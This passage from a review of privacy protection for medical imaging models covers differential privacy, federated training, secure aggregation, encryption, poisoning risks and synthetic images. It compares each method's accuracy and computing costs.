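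Even very weak differential privacy (DP) stopped the attack tested in one study. The attack assumes that a dishonest server coordinates training between hospitals, alters the model to capture images, and makes each hospital train on one image at a time. The server recovered nearly every image without DP and none with DP at ε = 10⁹. The researchers call it negligent to train on sensitive data without any DP, but they also warn that their results don't justify using any ε, however large, because future attacks could be better.

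The attack calculates the image exactly from the update, so a little noise spoils it. But an attacker who knows what chest X-rays generally look like might be able to remove some of the noise. There is also no useful theoretical limit on reconstruction at ε = 10⁹. With ε = 8, the worst-case risk was at most 0.04% for RadImageNet but 18% for the liver scans.

Ziller and colleagues' argument also depends on which harm matters. They consider membership inference of little practical relevance, because the attacker must already have the patient's scan. That is less convincing when membership reveals a diagnosis, and Knolle and colleagues conclude from their audit that preventing membership inference takes stronger DP than researchers had thought. (Two researchers, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, are authors of both papers.)

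The study of memorisation bias suggests that whether DP protects single records or whole patients can matter more than the exact ε. Memorisation bias occurs, without any attacker, when a model misjudges a patient's new records because it was trained on their old ones. Knolle and colleagues tested DP on models that read electrocardiograms from two large collections. When DP protected single records, many predictions still changed significantly at ε = 1, and some changed by more than 40 percentage points at the loosest setting.

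When DP protected whole patients, the problem almost disappeared. Across values of ε from 1 to 1,000, the researchers found at most two affected later records in one collection and none in the other. This supports Ziller and colleagues' view that a loose guarantee can prevent a practical harm. But to protect whole patients, the researchers trained only on each patient's latest record, which removed more than two-thirds of the records. This reduction partly caused the models' loss of accuracy and may also have changed how much they memorised. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for X-rays or CT scans.

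A very large ε is therefore better than no DP when the main worry is that someone will reconstruct images from training updates. A team that must guarantee that membership stays hidden should aim for a per-patient ε of around 1 to 3.

### Which patients lose accuracy

Clipping most affects the images that would otherwise change the model most, and these are often unusual. Clipping protects Maria, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn about her rare condition.

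In the 2024 X-ray results, AUC tended to fall most for the findings that were already hardest to detect. With ε = 7.89, it fell by 0.038 for congestion but by only 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. The number of images showing a finding made almost no difference to the size of the drop.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that DP largely doesn't increase discrimination by age or sex. Their figures for age are less reassuring:

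| Patients | AUC without DP | AUC with ε = 7.89 | AUC with ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 80 and over | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
| Gap | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.052 |

Accuracy started lower for older patients and fell further, even though the training set had about 21,000 images of patients aged 80 and over and only about 4,000 of patients under 30. The researchers suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients have fewer other illnesses and can hold the right position.

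In the 2026 study, accuracy was also usually lowest for patients aged 70 and over. Strict DP lowered average AUC by 0.059 for the worst-served group when the model was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, and by 0.178 for the whole test set when it was pretrained on ImageNet. A suitable starting model therefore matters for fairness as well as overall accuracy.

The gap between groups can be misleading on its own. Under strict DP, the models trained from random weights had the smallest age gap because they were close to guessing for everyone, so a hospital should report each group's accuracy alongside the gap. The 2026 study couldn't do this for race because its data didn't include it, and the 2025 review found that most medical studies of DP don't examine fairness.

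### Computing time

Training with DP takes more computing because it requires a separate gradient for each image and often works best with large batches and many passes through the data. For RadImageNet, Ziller and colleagues used batches of 3,328 images with DP and 16 without. They trained the private model for 50 passes with four altered versions of each image per pass, so training processed each image about 200 times.

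Direct comparisons of training time for the same diagnostic model with and without DP are hard to find, but the memorisation study gives a rough idea of the scale. Its DP experiments took about 8,200 hours on A100 graphics processors, or two to three hours for each of several thousand models. The researchers had to shrink the models from 14 million weights to 1.9 million to make this feasible. A hospital could easily train one such model, but training 200 to measure each patient's risk would take around 500 hours.

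These costs may help to explain why few hospitals use DP. Moritz Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics haven't widely adopted it.

### Choosing ε

Researchers often choose ε by copying earlier papers or testing how much accuracy the model loses. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, found that researchers gave little clinical justification for their choice of ε and rarely consulted patients about it.

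A better approach is to decide how much an attacker could be allowed to learn. Suppose a model's training set contains only patients from an HIV clinic, and the hospital wants to ensure that someone with a 1% suspicion about a patient can never become more than 10% sure. The odds would rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9, an 11-fold increase, so

ε = ln 11 ≈ 2.4

That limit is per patient, so if the hospital uses at most six images of each patient and its software protects single images, it needs an ε of 0.4 per image. The 2024 study, with about 150,000 X-rays, gives an idea of how much performance this could lose. Its AUC was 0.897 without DP, 0.840 with ε = 0.54 and 0.831 with ε = 0.29. Using fewer images per patient would allow a larger ε for each image but leave less data for training.

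The hospital should test its training settings on public images first, because choosing the best of many models trained on private images can itself reveal something about those images. For the same reason, it shouldn't claim a smaller ε because the best version of the model came early in training. In one of the 2026 runs, the best version had used an ε of only 0.2, and the planned limit was 1. The guarantee is still that of the whole run, as the researchers say, because they chose that version after training ended.

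If no acceptable ε gives adequate accuracy, the hospital could look for a better starting model, collect more images or restrict access to the trained model. Raising ε until the accuracy looks good would defeat the purpose of setting a limit.

Training methods with the same ε and δ can provide different protection. Kaiser and colleagues show two ways of adding noise that both satisfy ε = 2 and δ = 0.08 but give an attacker noticeably different advantages. These values describe only one point on a curve, and the rest of the curve depends on the noise and how the software samples the images. A team should therefore publish the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps as well as ε and δ. It should also state whether the guarantee covers images or patients, and whether it compares training sets by removing a record or replacing one. Replacement can double ε because it means removing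 one record and adding another.

Letting each patient choose their own ε can put other patients' privacy at risk. Some systems protect patients who choose a low ε by using their records less often, then use other patients' records more often to keep batches the same size. Kaiser and colleagues showed that people can exploit this by coordinating their privacy settings to expose someone else. The attacks succeeded against 62% of the people targeted, without violating anyone's formal privacy guarantee.

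### What clipping and noise do against poisoned images

DP limits the influence of every training image, including those an attacker has altered. An image with a false label often produces a large gradient because the model assigns that label a low probability, and clipping limits how much that gradient can change the model. With ε = 1, adding one poisoned image can raise the probability of any outcome, such as a working backdoor, to at most about 2.7 times its original value plus δ.

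This protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds more images, just as it does for a patient with many scans. For 250 poisoned images, ε must be about 0.009 to guarantee that they make a backdoor no more than ten times as likely. None of the diagnostic models above had an ε near that low.

A rough calculation shows why the noise doesn't hide a large group of poisoned images. A model that trains on ChestX-ray14 in batches of 128 takes 876 steps to go through the collection once. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in any one direction adds up over those steps to about √876, or 30, times the clipping limit C. One poisoned image can move the model by at most C, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. If 250 images share a trigger and all push in the same direction, they can move the model by up to 250C, about eight times the noise.

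This calculation exaggerates the attacker's strength, because real poisoned images wouldn't all push the model in exactly the same direction, and their influence would shrink as the model learned the trigger. But the same calculation applies to 250 genuine images of a rare disease, so enough noise to keep the model from learning the backdoor would probably also keep it from learning the disease. Published tests of DP against poisoned medical images are hard to find, so a team shouldn't assume that a model trained with DP is free of backdoors.

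DP also does not remove a backdoor from a downloaded starting model. It might help preserve one, because clipping and noise limit how much the hospital's clean images can change the weights.

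## Federated training, encryption and synthetic images

A hospital that doesn't want to share real scans can keep its images and train a model jointly with other hospitals (federated training), let outsiders run computations on its images without being able to take them away, or publish artificial images. These approaches limit who receives the scans, but none stops the finished model from leaking information about patients. Federated training also makes poisoned images harder to find.

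### One round between three hospitals

Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, trained a model across university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with a coordinating server in Darmstadt. The model outlined tissue on microscope slides of bowel cancer. Each round had four steps:

1. The server sent the current weights to all three hospitals.
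2. Each hospital trained the model for one pass through its own slides.
3. Each hospital sent back its new weights, but no images.
4. The server averaged the three sets of weights and started the next round from the result.

The standard method, federated averaging, gives more influence to hospitals with more data:

new weight = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight from hospital k, nₖ is the amount of training data there, and n is the total. Cologne and Essen each had three training cases and Leipzig had six. If they returned values of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30 for one weight, and the server averaged them in proportion to the number of cases, the new value would be 0.26.

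The 130 rounds took about two and a half hours, although one hospital had unreliable Wi-Fi. Messages went through a relay server, so no hospital had to open its firewall. The hospitals didn't share their slides with each other or with the people running the server, but the server received each hospital's weights, and every participant got the finished model.

### Accuracy compared with pooled training

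The federated model reached a Dice score of 0.754, compared with 0.719 for a model trained on all the slides in one place. Babendererde and colleagues conclude that federation did not reduce accuracy in their setting. However, the comparison used only 12 training cases and four test cases, all from public collections. It shows that the system works behind real firewalls, but provides very little evidence about accuracy.

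Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics*, had better data but simulated the exchange between hospitals on one computer. They used slides of suspected melanomas from 923 patients at six German hospitals and trained on slides from five. The model trained on pooled data did better on new slides from those five hospitals, while the federated model did slightly better on slides from the sixth.

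*Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark on public datasets, found that federated training reduced performance slightly for outlining brain tumours but substantially for MIMIC-CXR, even with the best federated method tested. The worst method reached an AUC of only 0.712 on MIMIC-CXR.

| Images | Measure | Federated | Pooled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer slides | Dice | 0.754 | 0.719 | Babendererde and colleagues |
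| Melanoma slides, same five hospitals | AUC | 0.858 | 0.902 | Haggenmüller and colleagues |
| Melanoma slides, sixth hospital | AUC | 0.913 | 0.905 | Haggenmüller and colleagues |
| Brain tumour scans | Dice | 0.841 | 0.849 | *Med-MMFL* |
| MIMIC-CXR | AUC | 0.848 | 0.924 | *Med-MMFL* |

AUC can hide a large number of missed melanomas. On slides from the five training hospitals, the federated model missed about 15 of 37 melanomas, while the pooled model missed about six. The federated model also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the difference in missed melanomas comes from where its threshold fell.

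This may be common. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 healthcare studies in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*. Pooled training did better in 78% of comparisons that used accuracy or Dice, which depend on a threshold, but in only 51% of those that used AUC, which doesn't. A hospital that adopts a federated model should therefore check the threshold on its own patients.

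Small hospitals have the most to gain from federated training. In *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, a model that one small hospital trained alone misjudged an angle at the base of the spine by 16.5 degrees on average. The error was 6.9 degrees with federated training and 7.0 degrees with training on pooled data.

In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline organs using 310 CT scans of children with cancer in Utrecht and Heidelberg. The hospitals exchanged model weights rather than simulating the exchange, which took less than 3% of the training time. The study had no model trained on the pooled scans for comparison.

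The federated model's average Dice score was only 0.003 to 0.007 higher than those of the local models. The benefit was clearer in 16 scans of patients who had lost a kidney. Heidelberg's model outlined a missing kidney ten times, Utrecht's three times and the federated model twice. But the federated model also missed some kidneys that were unusually small or in the wrong place.

### Membership inference on the finished model

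Keeping images in place doesn't stop membership inference, because the finished model can still respond differently to images it was trained on. In *Res-MIA*, Zare (2026) attacked a finished federated model using only its outputs and reached an AUC of up to 0.88. The model classified small everyday photographs, so the figure may not apply to scans.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021) simulated eight participants who jointly trained a model to estimate people's ages from brain MRI scans. Each participant then tried to work out whose scans the others had used. When the participants had similar data, all 56 attacks beat guessing, with an average accuracy of 58–60%. When the amount of data and the patients' ages varied between participants, fewer than half of the attacks beat guessing, but some were right up to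 80% of the time.

Attacks on a model trained in one place were more accurate than attacks on a federated model, reaching 78–83%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that federated training reduces overfitting, but they also found that the risk rose with each additional round. These figures are averages over patients, and the audit by Knolle and colleagues shows that a low average risk can hide a few patients at very high risk.

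Differential privacy (DP) can limit this risk, but it lowers accuracy further. *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* reports an accuracy of 98.9% with pooled training, 95.9% with federated training, and 93.0% after adding DP and secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's update. The paper attributes the second drop partly to encrypted communication. The noise from DP is a more likely cause, since secure aggregation should give the server essentially the same total as adding up unencrypted updates. In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, heavier noise reduced accuracy by 10 to 50 percentage points.

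### Hiding each hospital's update

The people running the server can learn more from one hospital's updates than from the finished model. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues tested this in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (2026), using a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. They gave the attacker the patients' original scans and every update from four centres. The attacker could tell which scans a centre had trained on, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

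Secure aggregation lets the server add up the hospitals' updates without seeing any single one. Suppose hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig want to total the values 3, 5 and 10. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, then one adds it to its value and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Hospital | Real value | Adjustments | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | 3 | +7 (shared with Essen), +4 (shared with Leipzig) | 14 |
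| Essen | 5 | −7 (shared with Cologne), +2 (shared with Leipzig) | 0 |
| Leipzig | 10 | −4 (shared with Cologne), −2 (shared with Essen) | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the server gets the right total. In practice, they are random and large enough to hide the real values.

With secure aggregation, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, and the artificial CT scans were as good as before. Raggio and colleagues call these AUCs near-random, but 0.23 is far from 0.5. An attacker who knew to reverse every guess would get an AUC of 0.77. The four centres had only 79 patients between them, so the 0.23 could be due to chance, but it needs another test.

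Even with secure aggregation, two of three hospitals can cooperate to recover the third's update by subtracting their own from the total. The finished model is also essentially the same as it would have been without secure aggregation, so anyone who obtains it can still attack it.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis*, Truhn, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) used a limited form of it only to average the weights. The hospitals encrypted their weights, the server combined them, and the hospitals decrypted the result.

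Encryption, decryption and averaging took less than 1% of the computing time for a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI, and less than 5% for one that reads microscope slides. Accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of ordinary federated training. However, the method assumes the hospitals trust each other, because they hold the key instead of the server.

Encrypting the entire computation would protect more. For example, a company could run its model on a hospital's scans without seeing them. But it takes far more computing, and the encrypted data can be enormous. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, cites a system in which a 784-byte picture of a handwritten digit grew to about 367.5 MB. Processing 4,096 pictures together reduced this to about 92 KB each, still more than 100 times the original size. Samuelson's company promotes a competing method,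 and newer systems may be more efficient. For now, encrypting only the weights is much more practical for medical images.

### Poisoned data that nobody else can inspect

In federated training, only the hospital that holds the images can check them for poisoning. If an employee there tampers with them, the other hospitals see at most a set of weights.

The server can look for weights that differ sharply from the rest, or use the median instead of the average. If two hospitals send 0.20 and 0.24 for one weight, and a third sends 9.0 because its data are poisoned, the average is 3.15 but the median is 0.24. A poisoned value of 0.30, however, looks like an ordinary difference between hospitals.

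Raggio and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to one centre's training images. With heavy noise, ordinary averaging produced a useless model, while the median restored nearly normal performance in most cases. With light noise, the median helped less consistently, because the poisoned centre looked much like a centre with different scanners. They didn't test a backdoor, which could be harder to notice, but they cite earlier work in which a single compromised participant planted a backdoor in one round.

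Secure aggregation protects privacy by hiding each hospital's weights from the server, but the server normally needs to see those weights to calculate a median. The median can also suppress an honest hospital's contribution if its patients are unusual.

Abtahi estimates from a hypothetical scenario that finding the source of poisoning in a federated project could take more than a year. The reasoning is sound, because nobody can compare suspicious images across hospitals. Each hospital should therefore check its own images before training starts and keep the exact files it used, so that an investigator can examine them later.

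### Secure research environments

Researchers who work in a secure environment on the data owner's computers can see the scans, so they can check for poisoning in ways that federated training rules out. They need the owner's permission to export a trained model. Li and colleagues warn that exported models can carry data out, so exports need review.

Training doesn't require encrypted arithmetic, so it can run at normal speed if the owner has good enough hardware. The main costs are the computers and the staff who approve users, install software and review exports. Hospitals that want to combine their scans also have to trust whoever runs the environment.

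Hospitals can combine federated training with data pooling. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* describes Germany's RACOON network, which connects all 38 university radiology departments for federated training and has a secure cloud environment for datasets that hospitals can pool.

### How useful synthetic images are

A publisher can train an image generator on real scans and release only what it generates. Recipients then get no real scans, unless the generator has copied some from its training set. It is harder to tell whether a model trained on synthetic images can diagnose real patients.

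To measure how useful synthetic scans are for training, a publisher should train one model on real scans, another on synthetic scans and a third on both, then test all three on real scans. The test patients must not have been in the generator's training set, or the synthetic scans will look more useful than they are.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, made this comparison with tables of health data, not images. Their data covered 5,831 people in rural Korea, 48 of whom had had a stroke.

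| Training data | Result for stroke |
|---|---|
| Real | Found none of the cases |
| Synthetic, from one type of generator | Found some cases, with lower overall accuracy |
| Real with extra synthetic patients | More synthetic data didn't consistently help |

The lower overall accuracy isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a model that never predicts a stroke is 99.2% accurate on these data. But each test set contained only about five stroke patients, so detecting one more would raise the detection rate by about 20 percentage points. Lowering the threshold might also have let the models trained on real data detect some strokes. The generator was trained on the same few stroke patients, so it couldn't add much new information about the disease.

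Synthetic scans may have a similar problem with rare conditions. *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes a generator, trained across five sites, that makes brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. A classifier could tell the two groups apart at least as accurately in the synthetic scans as in real ones.

This shows that the synthetic scans contain signs of the disease, but not that a model trained on them would recognise it in real patients. The synthetic brains may be easier to classify than real ones, and they included fewer atypical cases. They still scored better on a standard measure of realism than scans from a generator trained on pooled data, because images close to the typical case score higher on it. A publisher who relied on this measure could release a collection with too few of the unusual patients that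 diagnostic models most need in their training data.

Training the generator with DP gives a privacy guarantee that doesn't weaken as more images are published. But generators often need long training runs, and ten times as many steps require roughly three times as much noise for the same guarantee, dataset and batch size. The noise is especially harmful for rare conditions, which is one reason Kim and colleagues didn't use DP.

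If outsiders need a model for only one diagnosis, training that model directly with DP may be better. A private generator makes more sense when many researchers want to study different questions. In either case, the publisher should measure accuracy for each rare condition separately.

### Images altered to prevent training

Some researchers have proposed data poisoning as a defence, in which the publisher adds faint patterns to images so that nobody can train a useful model on them. The patterns are easy to learn and correlate with the labels, so a model learns them instead of the signs of disease. It then does badly on ordinary scans, which lack the patterns.

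The protection may not last. Compressing or blurring the images can weaken the patterns, and a developer who also has clean scans can learn the real signs of disease from those scans. Developers can also keep trying new ways to remove the patterns from images they have already downloaded.

The method also fits poorly with the purpose of a public collection, because it obstructs honest researchers too. It might suit a small set of sample images that doctors can view while approved researchers get the originals elsewhere, but it wouldn't hide whose anatomy the images show.

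### Comparing the protections

Most of these protections cover only part of the process, so hospitals will usually need several. For example, they could combine federated training with secure aggregation and per-patient differential privacy, and each check their own images for poisoning.

| Protection | Re-identification | Membership inference | Inversion | Poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
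| Removing names, text and faces | Blocks the easiest methods, but anatomy can still identify patients | No protection | Recovered scans carry fewer identifying details | No protection, and can make tampering harder to trace | Manual checks, and sometimes less accurate models |
| Secure research environment | Keeps users from copying scans | No protection once a model leaves | Depends on reviewing exported models | Users can inspect the scans, which may already be poisoned | Hardware, staff and slower research |
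| Federated training | Scans stay at each hospital | Little protection | Updates and the finished model can still leak | Makes inspection harder | Coordination, and often some accuracy |
| Secure aggregation or encrypted averaging | Adds nothing for the scans themselves | Hides single updates, but not the finished model | Hides single updates, but not the finished model | Makes inspection harder still | Under 5% of computing time in Truhn and colleagues' tests |
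| Differential privacy | No protection for published scans | Strong if ε is small for each patient | Strong if ε is small, and some protection even if it is large | Weak against hundreds of images | Accuracy, especially in small collections and for rare conditions |
| Synthetic images | Good if the generator hasn't copied patients | Partial without DP | Partial without DP | The generator can learn from poisoned scans | Fewer unusual cases, and uncertain diagnostic value |
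| Images altered to prevent training | No protection | Only while nobody can train on them | Only while nobody can train on them | No protection | Makes the collection much less useful for research |
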